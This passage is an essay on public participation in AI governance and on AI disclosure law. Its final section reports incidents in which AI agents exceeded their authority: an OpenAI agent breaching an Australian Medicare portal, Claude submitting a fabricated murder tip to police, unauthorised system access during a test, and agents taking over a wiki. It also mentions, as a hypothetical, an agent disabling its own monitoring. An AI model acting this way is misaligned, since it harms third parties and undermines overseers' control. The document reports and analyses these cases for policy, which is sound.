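In May 2023, a few months before Anthropic published its results, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decisions about AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) argued that "no single individual, company, or even country" should dictate how AI behaves. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. The suggested questions included how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes, when it should give medical or legal advice, and whom it should draw when asked for a picture of "a CEO".

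Teams could write their own questions, but the grants covered only the behaviour of models. OpenAI chose this topic because it could change a model's behaviour according to the recommendations and compare the results. The recommendations were not binding, and the company said that finding better ways to ask the public mattered more than the answers.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the findings of the ten teams that won grants, out of nearly 1,000 that applied from 113 countries. One team worked with American participants to produce guidelines that each had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. In every session that team ran, a few people thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and were outvoted.

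Many teams found that opinions changed frequently, sometimes from one day to the next. This supports an objection that effective altruists made to Cremer and Kemp, that there is often no stable public opinion to follow. OpenAI concluded that a good process should aim to find people's more settled values and be repeated often enough to detect real changes in their views. Some teams also found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access.

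OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build on this work. In August 2025 the team published its main result, on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each one. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), people agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreement was over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

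The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it appears. The ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's fairly often whatever the Spec said. OpenAI acknowledged that this training probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants did not see the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised them as their own. The system still worked in roughly this way as of March 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change, that staff from several departments approve it, and that collective alignment is one of several sources of outside feedback.

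### Meta's Community Forums

Meta began earlier and has given people more opportunity to deliberate. It ran a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people in five countries in 2022, and then a forum on bullying in the metaverse, its name for shared virtual worlds. It worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on the metaverse forum and the later ones on AI. The lab uses a method called deliberative polling, in which participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question a panel of experts and then answer the survey again.

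Meta's first forum on AI took place over a weekend in October 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants considered 38 proposals, on questions such as whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot or remember their past conversations, and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with it. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys without joining the discussions, so that the researchers could tell whether the discussions had changed anyone's mind.

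Participants viewed AI more favorably afterwards. The share who said it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, and by four to five points in Germany and Brazil. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points. People who had never used a chatbot started out more cautious than those who had, and the two groups' views generally moved closer together.

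Participants heard arguments on both sides, noticed a drawback they had missed, and became slightly more favourable to AI. This is mild evidence against the panic objection, though a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave was unlikely to cause panic. A sceptic might also point out that a company that sells AI paid for the event. An advisory committee had vetted the briefing materials, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

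Chang and colleagues seem too generous in calling the participants highly representative. Recruiters interviewed 16,344 people, and about 9% of them took part. Almost 60% of the American participants said beforehand that they had used ChatGPT or something similar. In March of that year, the Pew Research Center had found that most Americans had heard of ChatGPT but few had tried it. Use grew quickly that year, but the forum probably attracted people who were already interested in AI, and weighting the sample by age or education would not fully correct for this.

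Meta held another forum in October 2024, where 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed how AI agents should interact with their users. The most recent was in November 2025, when 503 people in India and the United States discussed how people should use agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash among the other companies involved.

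Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote that the company publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them (Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). It is harder to find out what Meta itself has done with them. A company representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but added that Meta was still working out how best to use such input. In March 2026 Meta gave one example of a product change, saying that the metaverse forum had played a "direct role" in its decision to offer a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds.

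### What Anthropic did in 2026

Anthropic did not repeat the 2023 vote when it replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026. The new document is a long explanation of the values the company wants Claude to have, instead of a list of principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. Anthropic said it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, and would probably consult more experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions of the document. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 15 outside contributors in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy.

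This is much closer to the technocratic model than the 2023 experiment was. There is a reasonable case for it, because a document that explains how several values fit together is hard to assemble from statements that strangers voted on separately. But 15 reviewers picked by the company cannot give the constitution the kind of legitimacy Anthropic wanted in 2023.

Anthropic interviewed far more people in December 2025. Over one week it invited everyone with a Claude account, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers. Its first main question was what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and it later asked how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common hope was to do better work (19%). The most common worries were unreliable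 answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). About 15% worried about how AI is governed, and 7% about existential risk.

All the interviewees used Claude, so the results cannot represent people who avoid AI. Anthropic says it draws on the interviews when building Claude and got ideas from them for further research, including a study of Claude's effect on users' wellbeing. This is a sensible use of market research, but the interviewees had no vote on any decision.

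In a separate poll of the general public, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the poll. Trust in the federal government was also low, at 20%, while 43% trusted independent experts. Even so, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI.

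### Who chose the questions

Companies set the agenda in all these exercises. Meta decides which topics suit a forum, and it chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. OpenAI limited its grants to work on how models behave, and later selected the prompts that people ranked. None of the consultations asked participants to decide whether a company should build more powerful AI, or how fast. An item in Anthropic's poll came closest. In it, 27% of Americans put slowing AI development for safety among their top three measures, but nobody had promised to act on the answer.

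Choosing the question is a large part of the power to decide. A council that lets residents vote on the name of a new motorway has given them no say over whether to build it, however fair the vote. The moderators in Anthropic's experiment removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records and to design it to limit illegal uses. They had a good technical reason, since a list of principles for choosing between responses cannot control who opens an account. But for the same reason, they would presumably have removed a statement that Anthropic should stop training larger models, even if every participant had agreed with it.

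Critics call such exercises "participation washing", meaning that an organisation consults people to look accountable while keeping all the power. OpenAI named this as a danger when it announced its grants. The exercises did lead to the disability principle, the edits to the Model Spec and the speech tool, so the charge is too harsh if it means that nothing changed. But the companies gave up very little to make these changes. A company that lost money or time by following a recommendation it disliked would offer much stronger evidence of good faith, and none of the three has pointed to such a case. The French president at least promised in advance to pass on his climate assembly's proposals unfiltered, and people could see when his government fell short.

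The companies can reply that they never offered these exercises as a substitute for government. OpenAI described its programme as a complement to regulation. Huang and colleagues warned that their work could do harm by distracting people from governance decisions, or by making their method look suitable for those decisions when it was not. A company also has a practical reason not to ask its users how fast to build. If 1,000 Americans told Anthropic to slow down and it obeyed, its competitors would carry on, and people in other countries would have had no say. This is a good argument against settling the question through one company's consultation, but it does not justify letting the company decide alone. It suggests that somebody with authority over all the developers should consult the public, and Hélène Landemore would like that consultation to cover the whole world at once.

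## Citizens' assemblies on AI in Switzerland and Belgium

Universities and governments have also consulted the public about AI. Belgium's foreign ministry ran a citizens' panel over three weekends in early 2024, and two Swiss universities ran a citizens' assembly over four days in November 2025. No AI company chose the questions or the members. The members also had longer to learn about AI than the people the companies consulted, though the organisers still had much influence over what the members heard.

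### From the lottery to the vote

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually choose its members through two lotteries. They post thousands of invitations to addresses drawn at random, and most people ignore them. From those who accept, they draw the members in a second lottery, weighted by age, sex, education and other characteristics. The members question experts, who ideally disagree with one another, and discuss the answers in small groups, with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating. The groups then draft proposals, which the full assembly amends and votes on.

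The weak point is that few people accept. Suppose 30% of a region's people have a degree, and the organisers post 10,000 invitations. If 10% of the graduates and 5% of everyone else accept, the volunteers will be 300 graduates and 350 others. A simple draw of 40 members would then give graduates about 18 seats, although their share of the population corresponds to 12. To correct this, the organisers can use a quota, drawing 12 members from the 300 graduates and 28 from the 350 others. Each volunteer without a degree then has twice a graduate's chance of a seat.

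But a quota corrects only for traits the organisers measure. Suppose that half of the people with degrees and half of those without are interested in AI, and that interested people are three times as likely as the rest to accept an invitation. Three-quarters of the volunteers in each group will then be interested in AI. The organisers can fill their education quotas and still end up with about 30 interested members out of 40, when a representative group would have 20. They could add a quota for interest in AI, but no quota can correct for willingness to spend several days debating with strangers, because every volunteer is willing.

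If a population is evenly divided on a question, even a perfectly random group of 40 will split 25 to 15 or more unevenly about 15% of the time. A narrow vote in an assembly of this size is therefore weak evidence of what the whole population would decide.

### French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025

The Swiss organisers were EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva. The Federal Statistical Office gave them 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking regions. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of them, or 2.5% of the people who were sent a letter, were willing and able to attend for four days.

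| | Respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The weighted draw more than corrected for the surplus of graduates among the volunteers, presumably because graduates had also been more likely to answer the questionnaire. It only partly corrected the shortage of right-wing people, and the 8.1% figure represents just three people. Most members also voted regularly in referendums, so the assembly probably included few people who had given up on politics. The organisers suspected that some people had not replied because they felt they knew too little about AI. Anthropic's 2023 experiment deliberately excluded such people.

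On the first day Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works, what data and energy it needs, and what Swiss researchers were doing. Two members of parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, then discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, a group that wants more technical competence in Swiss government. The members sorted their concerns into eight clusters, narrowed these to five issues on the third day, and spent the fourth drafting proposals and editing them together on a large screen. They voted when they had to choose between drafts. The organisers' report gives no vote counts, so readers cannot tell which proposals divided the members.

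The report counts 20 proposals, though it prints only 19. The members asked for:

- a federal office for AI, and lasting public funding for AI research
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses
- a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work
- a law on good practice, with an independent body to check compliance
- a federal task force on cybercrime
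- more money for sports clubs, theatres and the Scouts, so that people keep meeting each other

A panel of AI specialists would be very unlikely to propose money for the Scouts, as the members did. Their proposal to fund research is more awkward, because their examples were EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss AI model that EPFL helped to build. EPFL had organised the assembly, paid part of the cost and supplied the main expert. The members rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and perhaps nobody pushed them. But people who spend four days as guests of an AI research centre, listening to its co-director, are likely to come away thinking that AI research deserves money. The report names no speaker who opposed such spending or wanted to stop building more powerful models.

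No public authority had commissioned the assembly, so none was obliged to respond, and the federal government does not appear to have done so. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* calls the report "a compass for policymakers". Salathé would like to repeat the assembly across all of Switzerland's language regions, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*.

### Belgium, 2024

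The Belgian panel had an official sponsor, the foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs), which organised it for Belgium's six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) records that 16,200 invitation letters brought 1,170 acceptances, or 7.2%.

The organisers tried to correct the bias both before and after the draw. People in less favourable economic circumstances accept invitations less often, so the organisers aimed half of the invitation letters at them. They paid each member €320, arranged childcare and let everyone speak their own language. They also reserved a third of the 60 seats for people aged 16 to 25, some of whom would soon vote in a European election for the first time. Even so, only 10 members had at most a lower secondary education, against a target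 of about 13.

The members tried out 15 uses of AI, questioned experts and chose their own themes. In April they approved nine messages almost unanimously. The organisers recorded the objections. One member thought that charging AI developers for pollution would mainly punish research. Another abstained because he felt he had had little chance to influence the debate. Some thought the panel knew too little about economics to comment on it, and the members attached a disclaimer to the message on economics, saying they had no fully developed view and wanted a separate panel on the subject. This counts against the incompetence objection, because it is much safer to consult people who can tell where their knowledge stops.

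The members introduced their nine messages by complaining that citizens had little information about how AI was developing or what governments were discussing. They wanted governments and the media to make a large effort to inform them. They were also surprised by how little interest the Belgian media had shown in the panel. The organisers had invited journalists every weekend, but very few came.

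Belgian members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 over the three weekends, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The Swiss members and the participants in Meta's forum also became more favourable to AI. Petit and Oleart, who observed the Belgian sessions, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that the Belgian organisers worried about how critical of AI the members were, and changed the experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. The panel had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the increase in trust came from learning about AI and how much from the choice of speakers.

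The panel heard from more than 40 experts, mostly from research, consulting and business, but none from trade unions or digital rights groups. When a member asked why a session on military AI repeatedly covered Ukraine but omitted Israel's use of AI against Palestinians, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else. Petit and Oleart had seen worse in 2023 at a European Commission panel on virtual worlds, which one of the same firms helped to run. The organisers showed a Renault promotional video without presenting a critical view, and a member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse on the last weekend.

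Petit and Oleart call both panels "citizenwashing", meaning that the organisers used ordinary people to legitimise policies that big technology companies had already shaped. Petit and Oleart are persuasive about how the organisers ran the Belgian panel, but less so about what its members wrote. They say that the members paid little attention to social and environmental effects, yet one of the nine messages is entirely about AI's ecological footprint. The members also suggested taxing profits from AI and exploring a universal basic income, and warned that monopolies in AI could endanger democracy, which are not positions that a company like Microsoft would lobby for.

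The members presented their work to politicians, companies and civil society groups on 25 May 2024. They wanted the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to treat deepfakes as a high risk instead of a low one. But EU negotiators had settled the Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The organisers had also asked for a broad vision because they feared specific advice would quickly become obsolete. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* lists the lack of recommendations among the panel's merits, but without them a minister can welcome the panel's vision and do nothing about it.

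One member hoped the panel's work would lead to "concrete actions", according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*. AGE Platform Europe reported that Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, said at the closing event that Europe should "leave no one behind". The phrase was one of the panel's own slogans and did not commit her to any action. Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the panel, says the conclusions went to the European institutions, but no Belgian or European decision appears to have changed as a result.

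Political scientists disagree about how much to expect from assemblies. Heimann (2026), in *In Switzerland, the real debate on citizens’ assemblies begins now*, thinks their most exciting phase is about to start, while Welp (2026), in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism*, argues that they cannot restore trust. The Belgian figures support Welp's argument. Members' confidence that citizens chosen by lottery could handle complex issues rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5, but their trust in the federal government rose only from 2.9 to 3.0, and their trust in the European institutions fell from 3.5 to 3.4. Since three weekends of attention from ministers did so little for members' trust, the panel is very unlikely to have raised trust among the millions of people who never heard of it.

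### Extreme risk and the pace of development

Neither group had to say what chance of catastrophe it would accept, or how fast companies should develop AI. The Swiss programme lists no session on extreme risk, although the questionnaire had included questions about it. Of the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses. When asked to pick up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI.

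Yet the assembly included jobs among its five issues, but not loss of control. Perhaps the 40 members had different worries from the 734, or the briefings turned their attention to other issues. They also dropped one of their eight clusters as a separate theme, and the report does not identify which. They came closest to addressing loss of control in the preamble, where they asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves.

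The Swiss members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and asked politicians to act without delay. The Belgians reached a similar view. They noted that the world had agreements on nuclear weapons, climate and landmines but none on AI, and suggested that willing countries start one and let others join later, as happened with landmines. They also worried that such agreements would slow AI in Europe and give other powers an advantage, and they wanted to protect the rapid pace of European development. None of the Belgians' nine messages mentions extinction.

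Both groups saw that AI was developing faster than politics could respond, and both wanted politics to speed up. Nobody gave them the option of slowing AI down, so their answers don't show that the public opposes it. According to Petit and Oleart, questioning the development of AI was outside the scope of the Belgian panel, and the organisers stressed that Europe was lagging behind the United States and China. This emphasis probably made participants less likely to suggest that everyone slow down.

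### Which tasks suit an assembly

A proposal from August 2026 separates four tasks in governing AI that people often treat as one: stating values, diagnosing incidents, choosing emergency responses and reviewing conduct afterwards. It would have citizens' assemblies state the values and review the conduct.

Stating values includes saying how much risk is acceptable, and an assembly can spend months deciding that. Members of France's climate convention did something similar when they started from a target for cutting emissions and worked out which burdens would be fair. Experts disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe, but the organisers of an assembly on AI could ask members to consider several estimates. Members might accept a one in 10,000 chance for the sake of much better medicine but refuse one in 100, and a government could use that answer whichever estimate turned out to be right.

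Citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing incidents. If an AI agent disables the software that monitors it, specialists may have only hours or days to find out why, and the details could help an attacker make it happen again. The Belgian panel took four and a half months from its first letters to its final presentation. Time and secrecy are bigger obstacles than lack of ability, since the Cambridge board followed a technical dispute well when it had five months.

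Officials have to choose the response in an emergency, but an assembly could help set the limits beforehand. It might propose that a regulator can shut a data centre for two weeks without a court order, provided the regulator publishes its reasons and gets parliament's consent for any extension. If parliament enacted this proposal, the law would partly address Cremer and Kemp's worry that emergency powers outlast the emergency. However, a real crisis may not fit rules written in advance, and officials would then have to break the rules or let the harm happen.

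A citizens' assembly seems well suited to reviewing conduct, but such a review depends heavily on finding out what happened. The BSE inquiry had to establish what officials had known, and when, before it could judge them. An assembly could not have produced those findings, though it could have used them to decide whether fear of a panic excused the officials' reassurances. Reviewing an AI company would also require someone with the legal power to demand its internal records.

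The Belgian members favoured a similar division of work. They wanted governments to have experts as knowledgeable as the industry's, but insisted that these experts be independent and only advise, leaving the final decisions to elected politicians. This is very close to Dahl's view of experts.

### Assemblies and organised politics

Some political scientists object that assemblies rest on a false picture of politics, in which detached individuals reason together until they find the common good. Most people take part in politics through parties, unions, churches and movements, which have their own interests and compete for power. These groups also have a reason to honour a compromise, because they will face the same opponents again. The members of an assembly disband after the last weekend and have no organisation with which to punish a minister who ignores them.

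ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare providers, shows what organised groups can do that forty strangers chosen by lottery could not. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while its Muslim members supported the ruling. But the members had spent years negotiating with one another, and the coalition stayed together. In 2023 it helped to win a large package of social laws, although its allies had a majority of only one in the state senate.

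Organised groups can also settle technical questions. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* describes how American doctors, patients and donors' families argued over the algorithm that decides who gets a donated kidney, and reached a compromise most of them could accept. It took them about ten years, which is far too slow for AI.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, raises the related objection that an assembly with real power would ask everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose, and that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". This is a fair argument against giving an assembly the final say, but it has less force against one that only advises.

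Nenad Stojanović, a professor at the University of Geneva who helped to run the Swiss assembly, defends assemblies by arguing that they give members time, relevant information and a neutral setting, which turns "intuitive opinion into reflective judgment". That may be true, but it does not answer the point about power. A better reply is that organised politics neglects people who have no organisation. The industry is the best organised group in AI policy, while a freelance translator losing work to AI may have no union. A lottery can give the translator a seat. Organisers could also invite unions and campaigners to give evidence, which would have met one of Petit and Oleart's main complaints about Belgium.

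An assembly can also work alongside ordinary politics. In Ireland, proposals from similar bodies on same-sex marriage and abortion went to referendums, where parties, churches and campaigners fought over them and every voter had a say. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment, so supporters of the assembly's levy on job losses could try to put it to the whole country. They would need an organisation to collect the signatures, which somewhat supports the critics' argument.

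## What AI companies must disclose, and what they disclosed in 2026

Members of the Belgian panel complained that citizens had too little information about how AI was developing. Until recently, AI companies alone decided how much of that information to publish. California now requires the largest ones to publish some of it and to give the state more. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

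### What California requires

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second would take about three years to do that many. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

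SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. People will learn very little from the law about AI's effects on jobs or about biased decisions.

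Large developers must publish two kinds of document. The first is a framework that explains how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects the model from theft. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The second is a transparency report, published with each new model, that summarises the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

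SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk to accept, but requires it to publish a framework describing its approach. Voters can read the framework and, if they think it is too lax, look for a candidate who wants something stricter. A company can be penalized for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The drawback is that the penalty for breaking a framework gives companies a reason to promise less in it.

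More sensitive information goes only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

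Journalists cannot get these reports through California's public records law. The legislature exempted the reports because publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027 the office must report to the legislature and the governor every year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. If the first annual report counted four incidents, voters could not tell whether one company had all four, in which case it may be careless, or four companies had one each, in which case the technology itself may be hard to control.

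Late amendments to the bill removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures, excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which is much better than a silent omission. But "trade secrets" could cover most of what an outsider would like to know about a frontier model.

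The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The rules do not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such concerns.

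*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, defends this approach on the grounds that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. Under SB 53, the state trusts companies to manage the risks and in return collects evidence for better laws later. This is sensible if somebody outside the companies can check the evidence. Such people may be hard to find, because those who know enough to check the companies are often people the companies want to hire. By the time the guide appeared in November 2026, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI, and another writer had joined the California office that receives the incident reports, though there is nothing improper about any of these moves.

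### New York, the European Union and what is in force

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk, another law firm, says developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million before the law was finalized. The maximum for later violations fell from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

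The European Union relies more on disclosure to its regulator. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

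| | What the public gets | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | The framework, and a report with each new model | Incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York (RAISE Act) | The risk management documents | Registration, disclosures, and incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where necessary | The full framework and model reports, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

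European officials will therefore know more about a new model than their Californian counterparts, though European voters may know less. The European arrangement is closer to technocracy. It is defensible if officials are competent and voters can judge their work, but that work is hard to judge when voters see only summaries.

The EU code also expects signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. California requires companies to describe their approach to using outside evaluators, but not to hire any. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists a newer California law that creates a class of state-approved auditors, though no company has to use them. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether to make independent checks mandatory, place auditors inside companies and widen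 incident reporting.

California's law is the only one of the American state laws that binds developers in December 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have until then to register through a portal that opened on 10 November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the Illinois law also starts in 2027. The AI Act gave the European Commission the power to fine developers from August 2026.

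Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override them for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a single act of Congress could deprive voters of most of these disclosures.

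### Two incidents and how long the public waited

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or other personal information. The following month Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, the model submitted a made-up eyewitness account of an unsolved murder.

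The table dates each step, with the number of days since the previous one in brackets.

| | OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | Anthropic model, police tip |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 19 June | 18 July |
| The company had found it | by 12 August (54) | 28 September (72) |
| The company told the agency | 10 September (29) | 7 October (9) |
| The public found out | 24 September (14) | 9 October (2) |
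| Total | 97 days | 83 days |

The first three Australian dates come from documents that a minister tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out as a timeline. The timeline uses Australian time, so some American accounts date the breach to 18 June. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the date of the false tip, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date Anthropic told the police. The date of the tip's discovery is less certain because it comes from a blog post, Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which links to a local television station.

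In each case, the company itself apparently did not know about the incident for more than half of the delay. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Anthropic found the tip in its test logs. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, because the deadlines in SB 53 run from the day the company discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. Requiring companies to search their logs would probably do more to speed up public disclosure than cutting the deadline from 15 days to three.

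Finding such incidents can take a lot of searching. In a third case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests and found three other incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. It found the January incident only in August, while collecting transcripts to show METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing to show transcripts to an outside evaluator may have done more than any law to inform the public about this incident.

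OpenAI's behaviour after it discovered the Medicare breach is harder to excuse. It waited at least 29 days and then emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). OpenAI apologised for the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings earlier.

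The Australian government was also slow. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, two days before the announcement. The tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. Officials had a good reason to fix the portal before disclosing the breach, but worrying about who would announce it first looks more like news management.

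Anthropic was faster once it knew, though the Philadelphia police still called the overall delay "unacceptable". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company described the false tip as one of several cases but did not name the organisations involved. It said that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. It had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. Voters learned from the police themselves which force had received the tip.

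Neither incident seems to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which requires a death or injury, harm on the scale of a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. So even with the law in force, OpenAI could have kept the breach secret without violating the law's reporting rules. If the breach had counted, 29 days would have been nearly twice the limit, but the report would have gone to a California office that could not publish it by name. Voters need to hear about small failures like these because they show, before anyone dies, how well companies control their models.

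Sometimes the public learns about an incident only through the press. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. The public knows about the takeover because employees talked to Reuters, a risk that SB 53 does not protect them from.

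### Evaluators inside the companies

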